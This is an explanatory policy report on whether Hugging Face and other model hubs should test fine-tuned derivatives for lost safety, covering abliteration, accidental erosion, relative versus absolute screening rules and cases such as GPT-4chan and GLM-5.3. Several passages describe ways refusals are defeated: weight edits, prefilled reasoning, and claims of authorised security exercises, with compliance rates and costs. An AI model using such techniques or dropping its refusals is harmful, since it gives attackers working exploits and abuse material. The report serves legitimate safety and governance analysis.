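# Should Model Hubs Screen Fine-Tuned Derivatives for Lost Safety?

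## Model hubs, derivative models and what it means for safety to regress

A model hub is a website where users upload, find and download AI models. The largest, Hugging Face, holds about three million, and many are altered versions of a model someone else released. People alter models to suit a task or language, or to make them small enough to run on a laptop. Some alterations also deliberately or accidentally weaken or remove the original's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Since the hub often also stores the original, its operator could in principle compare the two before making the altered one available.

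### Repositories, inference hosts and Spaces

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, often billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access to the outputs. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or the models from Mistral and DeepSeek, has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. People often call these models open source even when, as *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) points out, the developer has not published the code that defines them.

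A hub is also called a repository because it stores files and gives out copies. Each model has a page with its weights, some configuration files and usually a model card, a document in which the uploader describes the model. Once a user has downloaded the files, the model runs on the user's machine, and the hub's operator can no longer observe it. An inference host instead runs the model on its own computers and returns only the outputs, so the user doesn't need powerful hardware, and every request and answer passes through the host.

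Hugging Face both stores models and runs them. Its "Spaces" are free demos that let anyone run a model in a browser with one click. The site had 1.5 million of them in July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the research group AI Forensics. The difference matters for screening because switching off a Space ends its use, while deleting a model file leaves every earlier copy working. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises people who build demos to load models from the hub rather than an outside source, so checking stored models would also cover many of the demos that depend on them.

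Commercial inference hosts have carried few models with their safety behaviour removed. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one such model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many hosts. At least at that time, people who wanted such a model mostly had to download it.

### How people make derivatives

A derivative is a model made by altering or adding to the weights of another model, called its base. In the cases relevant here, the base has usually been through safety training, in which its developer teaches it to refuse some requests.

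Full fine-tuning continues training the base model on new examples, such as legal documents, and may change every weight. It produces a complete model as large as the original.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that the user loads together with the base model, whose own weights stay unchanged. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common type, the addition to each table of weights is the product of two much thinner tables. Adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 table, which holds nearly 17 million weights, may therefore take only about 131,000 new ones.

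Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and needs no further training. If one of the original models lacks safeguards, the merged model can lack them too while being more capable.

Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 or 32. A model with eight billion weights shrinks from 16 gigabytes at 16 bits to 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

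Edits that suppress refusal change a model's weights directly. They build on 2024 research by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Models edited this way are called "abliterated". "Uncensored" is a broader term for any derivative that refuses little or nothing, however it was made.

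Uploaders on Hugging Face can name the base model in the model card's metadata, and the site then infers one of four relations: adapter, merge, quantized or finetune. There is no category for suppressed refusals, so an abliterated model gets one of these four labels, which describes how the file was made but not how the model's behaviour changed.

Some derivatives have derivatives of their own. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) drew family trees from the declared links between models on Hugging Face. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members across five generations. IBM's base model had eighteen direct children, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies, and every later generation descended from two of the fine-tunes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads, a small but not negligible share, went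 to models that had been altered at least twice.

### The size of the hub, and its prospective owner

Bouchaud and Semenzin report over 2.9 million models on the hub in July 2026. A snapshot from July 2025 held 1.86 million, so the hub grew by more than a million models in a year, or more than 2,800 a day. Not all of these are derivatives, but derivatives of Qwen models alone arrived at roughly 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of 2026, according to a Hugging Face report of August 2026 quoted by Constellation Research. The report listed 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Alibaba puts the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Its figure may be higher because it includes copies hosted outside the hub, or derivatives whose makers never named Qwen as the base.

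It is hard to tell how many makers name a base model. They don't have to, since Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* describes model cards as optional. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models in 2025, and because the base is declared in the card's metadata, roughly 67% is the most that could have named one that year. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counted 3.02 million recorded parent-child links in the July 2025 snapshot, but this doesn't show what share of models name a base, because one merge can have several parents. A screener should expect many uploads with no stated base.

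Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the hub would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia hardware. He also named safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help improve, but did not say how. The US Justice Department has since begun asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The sale has not closed. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the target, subject to regulatory clearance.

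The purchase matters for screening because Nvidia also publishes models, and calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub. If the hub screened derivatives under Nvidia's ownership, one model developer would be deciding which of the other developers' derivatives the hub could distribute.

### Regression as a difference between two measurements

A safety regression is a measured worsening of a derivative's safety behaviour relative to its base. Take a fixed set of unsafe prompts, run both models on it, and record the share with which each complies. Then

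regression = (derivative's compliance rate) − (base's compliance rate).

The prompts, settings and scoring have to be the same for both models, or a difference in results may come from the test rather than the models. The prompts also have to be actually unsafe, because many safety-trained models wrongly refuse some harmless requests, which is called over-refusal, and a derivative that answers those requests has improved.

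*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models on prompts that asked for such things as election disinformation, criminal instruction and ways around regulations. On average, unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the unsafe requests and modified models with 80.0%. These are averages over two groups, so a hub deciding about one upload would need to compare that derivative with its own base model. The gap between them could be much smaller or larger than the average gap of 60.8 percentage points.

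Regression is measured relative to the base model, so it does not show how dangerous a derivative is. Suppose one derivative complies with 12% of unsafe requests where its base complied with 2%, and another complies with 72% where its base complied with 70%. The first has regressed five times as far but is still much safer. Some real models already have weak safeguards before any further fine-tuning. Bouchaud and Semenzin asked nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces to return a topless version of a clothed person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied with a single plain prompt. A derivative of any of those seven could not show a regression on that prompt, no matter how readily it complied.

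Choosing which model to compare a derivative with is harder when it has a long line of ancestors. If someone quantises an uncensored model, the copy will behave much like its immediate parent, so comparing the two will show almost no loss of safety. To find the regression, a hub has to compare the copy with the last ancestor that still had its safety training. In such cases, the useful meaning of "base" is that ancestor, even if the uploader has truthfully declared a nearer one.

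### Three ways for safety to get worse

Some makers remove safety on purpose. They usually advertise this because their users are looking for it, and Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites one team that stripped most of the protections from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200, and it notes that such changes did not substantially reduce performance on general tasks. Much of the demand exists because users give up little to get a model that does not refuse.

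Safety can also erode when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data, such as recipes or customer-service transcripts. The training may alter weights that refusals depended on, and if the new examples contain no refusals, nothing in them reinforces refusing. The maker doesn't intend this and can't know about it without a safety test. Searching for labels won't find these models either. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gathered its sample by searching names, tags and model cards for words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "unfiltered", which nobody attaches to a model they believe to be safe. Its figures therefore apply to deliberate removal and don't show how common accidental erosion is. Accidental erosion is the case in which comparing the model with its base would tell the uploader something new.

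Finally, a derivative may gain a harmful ability that its base lacked. Bouchaud and Semenzin document models on Hugging Face designed to undress real people in photographs. They do not trace those models to their bases, so the example illustrates this kind of ability but does not show how often derivatives add it. A test for such a gain has to score the quality of the result rather than whether the model refuses, because a base that cannot do something may never have learned to refuse it. Both models might comply with the request while only the derivative succeeds.

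Marketing can make the deliberate removal of safety restrictions look like added ability. Stokel-Walker found a derivative of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 that is described on its own page as "built for offensive cybersecurity". But GLM-5.3 already had considerable skill in this area. Anthropic researchers found in September 2026 that it developed exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and that with its safety restrictions removed it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. A maker could therefore produce a model that fits the description by removing the refusals, without teaching it any new skills.

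### What "could" and "should" each ask

To screen derivatives, a hub needs a check that can recognise a real decline in safety without flagging thousands of ordinary fine-tunes. The check has to be cheap enough to keep pace with some 2,800 new models a day, many with no declared base, and to cover a backlog of three million. It also has to work against uploaders who have a reason to hide what they did, for example by not declaring the base model or by altering the file until it no longer resembles its parent. Experiments can largely settle whether such a check is feasible.

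The case for screening depends partly on how much it would achieve. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, grants that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and distributing the finished models to everyone. The larger that difference, the more screening would achieve. A hub also needs some ground in its own rules, the base model's licence or the law for holding back a file that a user wants to share. That ground is harder to find when the file is a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) argues that AI systems can both "contain" content and act as open-ended tools, and counts them among the trickiest things that platforms have had to govern. A model's harm depends largely on what its users later ask for, so a moderator can't judge it as readily as a photograph.

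Some people object to the word "regression" on grounds of speech. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a tool for removing safety training, calls that training "censorship" and says that without it a model becomes "an answering machine". Anyone who shares his view will accept that a derivative refuses less than the original model but will consider that an improvement.

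## Choosing what to screen for

Before a hub compares models, it has to decide which changes should count against a derivative. Flagging every request that the derivative answers and the base model refuses would also flag harmless changes. A better choice depends on how often derivatives lose safety and what people do with the ones that have lost it.

### How many derivatives are openly uncensored

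*Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched Hugging Face for 18 terms, merged the results and discarded models that do not generate text. On 9 September 2025, that left 8,608 model pages from 1,303 accounts, or about 0.4% of the two million models then on the site. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The count could be too high or too low. The search terms included "roleplay", a label people also give to models for writing fiction. More than half of the pages hold files in GGUF, a format for running models on home computers, so many are probably repackaged copies of a smaller number of altered models. The search also missed uncensored models without such labels.

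New uncensored models appeared fastest in the second half of 2024, and growth had slowed by August 2025. The study links the slowdown to a shortage of notable new base models, since earlier jumps had followed major releases. That pattern has continued. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Stokel-Walker's July 2026 figure of more than 6,500 models doesn't show a decline from 8,608, because it covers only models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", while the larger count used 18 search terms. Stokel-Walker also doesn't say who did the counting.

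Downloads are much more concentrated than uploads. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads in the 2025 sample, and twenty supplied 85.8%. A hub worried only about openly uncensored models could therefore cover most downloads of them by reviewing a few dozen accounts, without testing every upload.

The altered models' behaviour varied by subject. The study tested 20 of them and five unaltered models on 50 unsafe prompts. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from almost nothing in the unaltered models to more than 75% in the altered ones. It rose least on prompts that invited biased or stereotyped answers, perhaps because the people who remove refusals care less about those. Only about 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense, so the alterations had not broken them. At least one altered model was derived from one of the five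 unaltered models, and it complied more often than its base.

### Erosion in ordinary fine-tunes

Searches like these miss accidental losses, but Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured some directly. They started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models, filtered them by how well their makers had documented them, and picked a few by hand. They ran these on 15 public benchmarks and compared each with the safety-trained version of its base.

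Eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B family were on average 4.9 percentage points less safe than the safety-trained version. One of the eight is the original Llama model from before safety training, so it is not a derivative of the version used for comparison. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B were on average 0.7 points safer than their base. Results varied widely among the 11 actual fine-tunes, of which eight had become less safe, two of them by more than 13 points.

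The table gives five of the 11. Positive numbers mean that the derivative did worse than its base, in percentage points.

| Derivative | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Refusing harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterated (refusals removed on purpose) | +1.9 | −0.7 | +2.0 |
| hh_harmful (trained on harmful data) | +2.7 | −2.9 | +18.6 |
| Sushi-Coder (programming) | +13.5 | +15.8 | +9.0 |
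| CyberXP_Agent (cybersecurity) | +2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (calling other software) | −18.5 | −8.2 | +29.7 |

A hub that flagged every safety loss above five points would have caught the programming model but passed the one altered specifically to stop refusing. One possible reason is that the safety score averages five benchmarks, including tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), and the small base model may have done badly on some of them before it was altered. Whatever the cause, a broad average can miss the alteration a hub is looking for. Model names are no more reliable, since the cybersecurity model had become less willing to help with cyber misuse.

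The model in the last row complied with far fewer harmful requests than its base, but its refusal rate on harmless requests was nearly 30 percentage points higher. A test that counts only harmful answers would score this as an improvement, and would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything.

Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so "eight of 11" is not an estimate for the whole hub. No one has published a figure from a random sample of uploads, and a hub could produce one more easily than anyone else.

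Controlled experiments show that accidental loss of safety can be large. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) did the safety training themselves, so they knew exactly which examples it used. They taught Llama-2-7B to follow instructions and mixed in about 7,700 harmful requests paired with safe responses. The model's harmfulness score, which rises as attacks on it succeed more often, was 3.3%, compared with 63.3% for a version trained without the safety examples. Fine-tuning the safety-trained model on Alpaca, a general collection of 52,000 instructions and answers, raised its score to 32.3%. Fine-tuning it instead on 16,000 chat conversations and their summaries raised the score to 29.7%.

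Their explanation is that safety training covers a fairly narrow range of examples. If the model represents later training data similarly to those examples, the new training disturbs the patterns that refusals depend on. To test this, they ranked the safety examples by similarity to Alpaca and trained one model on the 5,000 most similar and another on the 5,000 least similar. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the first scored 44.7% and the second 39.7%. The biggest gap they found, 10.3 points, appeared when they also mixed some safety examples into the fine-tuning data.

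So similarity makes a modest difference, but most of the erosion happened regardless of it. Even training on the least similar examples raised the model's score by 33 points from its initial 6.7%.

Inspecting the training data would not have revealed the problem either. In another experiment, Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned the model on just 100 harmless-looking Alpaca examples that asked for lists. Its score rose to 69.7%, higher than the 64.0% it reached with 100 examples of harmful requests and answers. A hub has to examine the resulting model to catch this kind of loss.

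### What people do with uncensored models

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for uncensored models and then for the products that use them. Running every model was impractical, so they followed the connections listed on model pages. A model fine-tuned from an uncensored base, on data with all refusals removed, is probably uncensored too. Starting from 1,218 known uncensored models and 171 labelled datasets, they trained a system to extend the labels across a network of 17,104 models. It marked 11,598 as uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84 of these and found that all were uncensored, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.5%.

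They then examined 188 AI applications on the web and found that 52 ran on uncensored models. They found another 229 on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. People on the forums mainly wanted the models for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced users were teaching newcomers to build their own substitutes for WormGPT, a commercial AI service for criminals.

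This is good evidence that criminals want uncensored models and take them from public hubs, but weaker evidence of how much crime results. Lin and colleagues count sexual role-play and storytelling as cybercriminal activities alongside hacking and malware. Some of the role-play involved children, which is grave, but much erotic fiction about adults is legal in many countries, so not all 52 applications are criminal services.

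The most detailed evidence on what a stripped model could do concerns GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Vonk reports that, given known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit (working attack code) in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, did so in 56. In a harder test that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%.

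Anthropic's researchers also tried three ways of getting around GLM-5.3's refusals, with 50 runs of each in a simulated setting. When they told the model it was in an authorised security exercise, it complied 64% of the time. When they wrote the start of its reasoning as though it had already agreed, it complied 92% of the time. After they edited its weights to suppress refusal, it complied every time.

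The claim that GLM-5.3 complies with all harmful requests once someone removes its safeguards comes from that last result, which applies only to those 50 runs. The edited model still refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90% before the edit. Stokel-Walker reports that the uploader of one abliterated GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face claims a refusal rate of 7.5%, which is within that range. The edit cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing time, and the researchers estimated that an experienced team could do it for $1,200.

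Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its warning about open weights also suits its business, as Vonk points out. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.3 separately and called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but placed it about four months behind the best American models.

Evidence of actual harm is harder to find. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. But that is a short time, and victims may never learn which model helped write an attack. For now, the case for screening cyber models rests on their demonstrated ability and the visible demand for them rather than on a record of damage.

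### Worse than the base, or above a fixed limit

A hub can turn this evidence into a rule in two basic ways:

- A relative test flags a derivative if its compliance rate exceeds its base's by more than an allowed margin.
- An absolute test flags a derivative if its compliance rate exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the base does.

A good argument for the relative test is that it holds uploaders responsible only for what they changed. If the base model is available on the same site, removing a derivative that behaves no worse than the base protects nobody, because anyone can download the base instead. The hub also doesn't have to decide how much risk is tolerable in general.

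The main weakness of screening for regression from the base model is that a derivative can pass because its base refuses little. One of the five unaltered models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a version of Qwen-14B that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its own larger model, complied with 39% of the unsafe prompts, while the other four complied with 18% or fewer. Suppose two new derivatives each comply with 45%, one built from the DeepSeek model and one from any of the rest. They would be equally dangerous on these prompts, but a hub with a ten-point margin would pass the first, which regressed by six points, and flag the second, which regressed by at least 27.

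Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a more extreme case. It has no safeguards and more than 19 million downloads. Lin and colleagues include it in their 11,598 uncensored models because they count any model that lacks safeguards, whether or not someone removed them. Under a relative test, none of its derivatives could count as regressed, even one fine-tuned on harmful material.

The size of a regression also depends on how the tester asks. On plainly harmful requests, editing GLM-5.3's weights cut refusals by at least 78 points. But the unedited model already complied 92% of the time when someone wrote the opening of its reasoning, compared with 100% for the edited model. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can do this, so the edit gives a skilled attacker little that is new and helps someone who simply types a request much more. A hub that tests with plain requests is in effect screening for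 that second kind of user, which seems right because the skilled attacker doesn't need the hub's help.

An absolute test avoids these difficulties. It treats equally harmful models equally, and it works when the uploader has named no base. But a hub could not fairly apply it only to derivatives. If the limit were 30% compliance, the hub would have to block DeepSeek's model too, or explain why it holds hobbyists to a stricter standard than large companies. Someone who fine-tuned that model on recipes without changing its 39% compliance rate would also have their upload blocked for a weakness it inherited.

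A fixed limit on compliance is also a poor measure of danger because it ignores what the model can do. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, and both models scored zero on Anthropic's test of taking full control of a program. If someone removed the refusals from GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3, the two might get the same compliance score, but only GLM-5.3 could carry out that attack. Such differences will matter more as open models improve. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that recent open-weight models perform like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

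### When a lost refusal is not a loss of safety

R1 1776 shows how a careless relative test can go wrong. Perplexity, an AI search company, released it in February 2025 as an altered version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. When asked about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, the original avoided the question or gave the official position. Perplexity listed about 300 such topics with the help of experts and trained the model to answer questions about them.

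It is a mistake to treat everything the base model refuses as unsafe. Suppose a hub builds its test from 100 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 refuses, 30 of them political. If its derivative R1 1776 answers those 30 and still refuses the other 70, the test would record a 30-point regression, although the model is no more useful to a criminal than before.

A published set of unsafe prompts can include some that a hub shouldn't screen for. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* uses 50 prompts, some of which test whether models follow Chinese regulation, including rules on social stability. The study counts answers to these as compliance with unsafe requests. That makes sense for a study of how models fit different countries' laws, but a hub that adopted the whole set would be enforcing Chinese speech rules on users everywhere.

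A hub can avoid this problem by choosing prompts according to the harm an answer could do, before looking at what the base model refuses. It would then ask R1 1776 the same questions about exploits and weapons as any other derivative. The model's political purpose should not exempt it, because Hsiung and colleagues showed that training on harmless material can weaken unrelated refusals, and training on answers about Chinese history might do the same. The hub would still have to decide which subjects count as harmful, and its decision will be easier to defend for malware than for disinformation.

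### Matching the test to the harm

No single rule suits every kind of harm. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, the base model's behaviour is a bad standard, because most of the image-editing models that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested had weak safeguards. A hub needs an absolute rule here, and has to apply it to base models too. The same goes for sexual images of children, but producing one as a test is a crime in many countries, so the hub would have to rely on other evidence, such as the training data or the uploader's description.

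Hubs should screen cyber models in two steps because, as Anthropic's researchers acknowledge, defenders need these models too. The hub could first test whether the derivative can do serious damage, for example by building complete exploits. It would compare the derivative's refusals with the base's only if it can. This would spare thousands of small models that have lost some refusals but could not carry out an attack. It would still catch a derivative that had learned new attack skills, as long as the hub tested the derivative itself instead of assuming its abilities matched the base's.

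The argument for a fixed limit on help with biological and chemical weapons is based on the possible harm rather than on observed misuse. One success could kill many people, so a derivative that gives dangerous help is not acceptable just because its base model already does. The catalogue that Lin and colleagues compiled covers sexual content, hacking and malicious code, so it does not show how often people seek help with such weapons.

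A relative test works best for general refusal, where no level is obviously correct and the useful information is that something has changed. The test needs a fixed point of comparison. If the hub allowed a loss of five points and compared each model only with its immediate parent, five successive derivatives could lose 25 points in total without any being flagged.

| Harm class | Suitable test | What would trigger a flag |
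|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Absolute | The model produces them on request, whatever its base does |
| Sexual images of children | Absolute, without generating images | Training data, description or other evidence shows that the model can make them or is meant to |
| Cyber | Absolute for ability, then relative for refusal | The model can build working attacks and refuses clearly malicious requests less often than its base |
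| Biological and chemical | Absolute | The model gives substantial help towards a weapon, even if its base does too |
| General refusal | Relative to the last safety-trained ancestor | Compliance with harmful requests rises beyond the margin, leaving out political censorship and harmless requests |

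## What hubs and inference hosts check today

Hugging Face automatically scans every uploaded file for malicious code, but the scan does not test whether a model still refuses harmful requests. To control how models behave, it relies on written rules and user reports of violations. Companies that fine-tune models for customers on their own servers have come closer to real screening by testing the finished model before the customer could use it.

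### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face started with hardly any rules about models. Its first terms of service, from May 2021, required content to be lawful and not misleading, and let the company remove anything that caused it concern. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that a content policy of August 2022 set guidelines for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets only invited public feedback, and that in June 2023 the company replaced this policy with a single list of prohibited content covering everything on the site. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face named consent as the central value behind the list and promised to let users and uploaders settle conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary".

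Two of the policy's current prohibitions bear on cyber models. *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, part of ConductAtlas' independent archive of companies' terms, shows that as of May 2026 they cover content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". The policy also forbids any sexual content involving minors and sexual content "created without explicit consent", a phrase quoted in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

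Hugging Face evidently does not treat the removal of refusals as a violation in itself. It listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The company could read its rule on malicious code more broadly. Many capable coding models will write malware on request once someone has removed their refusals, so the rule might cover thousands of uncensored derivatives.

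Hugging Face also reserves the right to restrict content outside the categories listed in its policy, which ConductAtlas describes as a case-by-case assessment of emerging risks. The company could therefore start screening derivatives without rewriting its policy. But uploaders would not know in advance what standard their models had to meet, and the company would find it harder to defend its decisions.

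### Reports, tags, gates and appeals

Anyone can report a model from its page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the user picks a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and writes a description, which opens a public discussion attached to the model. Reports about comments go to the moderation team instead. Because model reports are public, the uploader can reply and other users can add evidence. But every visitor can also see that the model may do something forbidden, and some will want to use it for that reason.

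User reports work best on models whose names or descriptions show that they lack safeguards. If a model fine-tuned on recipes stopped refusing harmful requests, users would notice only if they made such a request, and few would. Accidental loss of safety is therefore likely to go unreported, even in popular models.

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists several responses to a flagged model short of deletion. Hugging Face can make the model less visible on the site, ask the uploader to gate it or make it private, or disable access to it. A "Not For All Audiences" tag in the model card's metadata warns visitors about violent or sexual content.

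Gating means making users accept terms or wait for approval before they can download a model. The uploader normally controls access and receives the contact details of users who are granted it. This suits a company that wants to know who is using its model. It is a weak control on an uncensored derivative, because the person controlling access is the one who removed the model's safeguards.

Hugging Face can remove content and suspend or close accounts for policy violations. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company by email or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, according to ConductAtlas. The policy version that ConductAtlas captured in August 2026 also requires uploaders, under a clause written for Australian law, to minimise the risk that their content could help someone produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. This makes the uploader responsible for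 checking, and Hugging Face does not ask for test results.

### What the malware scan looks for

Loading a model file can be dangerous even when the model is harmless. Many weights are stored in pickle, the default format of the widely used PyTorch software. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the stored data, and an attacker can add one that runs a program, such as one that steals passwords, when someone loads the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the site lists the outside code each pickle file calls, so that users can spot anything suspicious. Hugging Face also developed safetensors, a simpler format that stores the weights without executable instructions.

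Several scanners look for such attacks. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site runs every file through ClamAV, an antivirus program, each time someone changes a repository. Cisco provides a version of ClamAV with detection adapted to AI files. In October, VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would also appear on file pages.

Since October 2024, Hugging Face has also worked with the security company Protect AI, whose scanner catches "pickle, Keras, and other exploits", according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* (Keras is another library for building models). By 1 April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that it found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or just under 4% of the repositories. The Next Web (2026) repeated these totals in May 2026, although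 the hub had grown a great deal by then. The number of actual attacks is probably much smaller, because Protect AI flags anything that could run code on a user's machine, whatever its purpose.

Protect AI also looks for archives that write files where they shouldn't, and for "architectural backdoors", hidden behaviours built into the structure of a model. The backdoor search comes closest to checking behaviour, but it inspects how the model's calculations are connected, while safety training and fine-tuning usually change only the weights.

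When a scanner flags a file, Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the owner to delete it. Protect AI offers its own customers automatic blocking, so a stricter response is technically possible.

A clean scan doesn't show whether a model refuses harmful requests. Abliteration changes the values of some weights, but the new values are still ordinary numbers. An abliterated model in safetensors format could therefore pass every scanner. A model that does refuse them might get a warning because of the way its maker saved it. Users may easily take a green badge to mean more than that the file is safe to open.

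The scans are still a useful precedent because they show that a hub can check everything it stores, with outside companies doing much of the work, and keep the results for later visitors. Protect AI answered 226 million requests for scan results in one month, at about eight milliseconds each. A hub could store and display a safety score the same way, but producing the score would take far more compute because it requires running the model, which a file scanner never has to do.

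### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face's first major dispute over a derivative came in June 2022, before it had a content policy. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on more than 130 million posts from /pol/, a section of the message board 4chan known for racist and extremist content. He used the model to run bots that posted more than 30,000 messages there in a few days. He then published a video about the project and put the model on Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in the browser.

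In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer accepted that someone might train such a model for research but asked why Kilcher had released it to the public. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that he thought the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". After much internal debate, the company had still decided to keep the model, provided its card and the video warned of its problems and the browser version stayed off. Delangue argued that researchers could use the model to learn how such training data affects a model, and perhaps to study places like 4chan.

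Other users pointed out that switching off the browser version did little, since the real risk was that someone would download the model and automate it. Hugging Face rushed out its new gating feature and applied it to GPT-4chan, then soon disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient (2022), and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

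*Moderating Model Marketplaces* distinguishes three grounds on which a hub can judge a model: what its maker intended, what people have already done with it, and what they are likely to do with it. The intended use is the easiest to assess, because a moderator can read the model card. GPT-4chan's card described the model's limitations and strongly advised against deploying it in the real world without strict limits. The card suggested a research model, but its maker had already used it to flood a forum with abuse. Hugging Face at first gave more weight to the research value and then changed its mind.

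The notice that replaced the model did not make clear which reason had led to the removal. It described deliberately using the model to generate harmful content as a misuse, "given its research scope". That would be a reason to act against people who misused the model, but it doesn't explain why researchers also lost access.

Kilcher objected to the charge that he had designed the model to produce harmful content. He challenged his critics to name a harm it had caused that GPT-J or the older GPT-2 could not have caused. This is the argument for comparing a derivative with its base, but nobody in the discussion made a proper comparison. One user ran the demo four times on harmless text and got three offensive replies, including a racial slur and a conspiracy theory about Jews, but did not run GPT-J on the same text. Hugging Face could have given both models a few hundred ordinary prompts and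 counted the abusive replies. Counting refusals would have been useless, because GPT-J had never learned to refuse.

### A GLM-5.3 derivative

Four years later Hugging Face had a policy, but its decisions were no easier to predict. In early October 2026 it removed a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker reported in November that the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, with gated access, as well as an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, a different Chinese model. Other accounts offered derivatives marketed for offensive security. The makers of one said they had tested it by generating working keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types) and ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

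The removed model was probably taken down partly because its name put it within the ban on content designed for unauthorised access. The name can't be the whole explanation, since models with similarly explicit descriptions stayed up. Perhaps someone had reported only one of them. Stokel-Walker does not say whether the removed model behaved differently from the one that stayed. If it didn't, the removal changed only what the uploader could call the model, and anyone who wanted it could accept the conditions and download the other.

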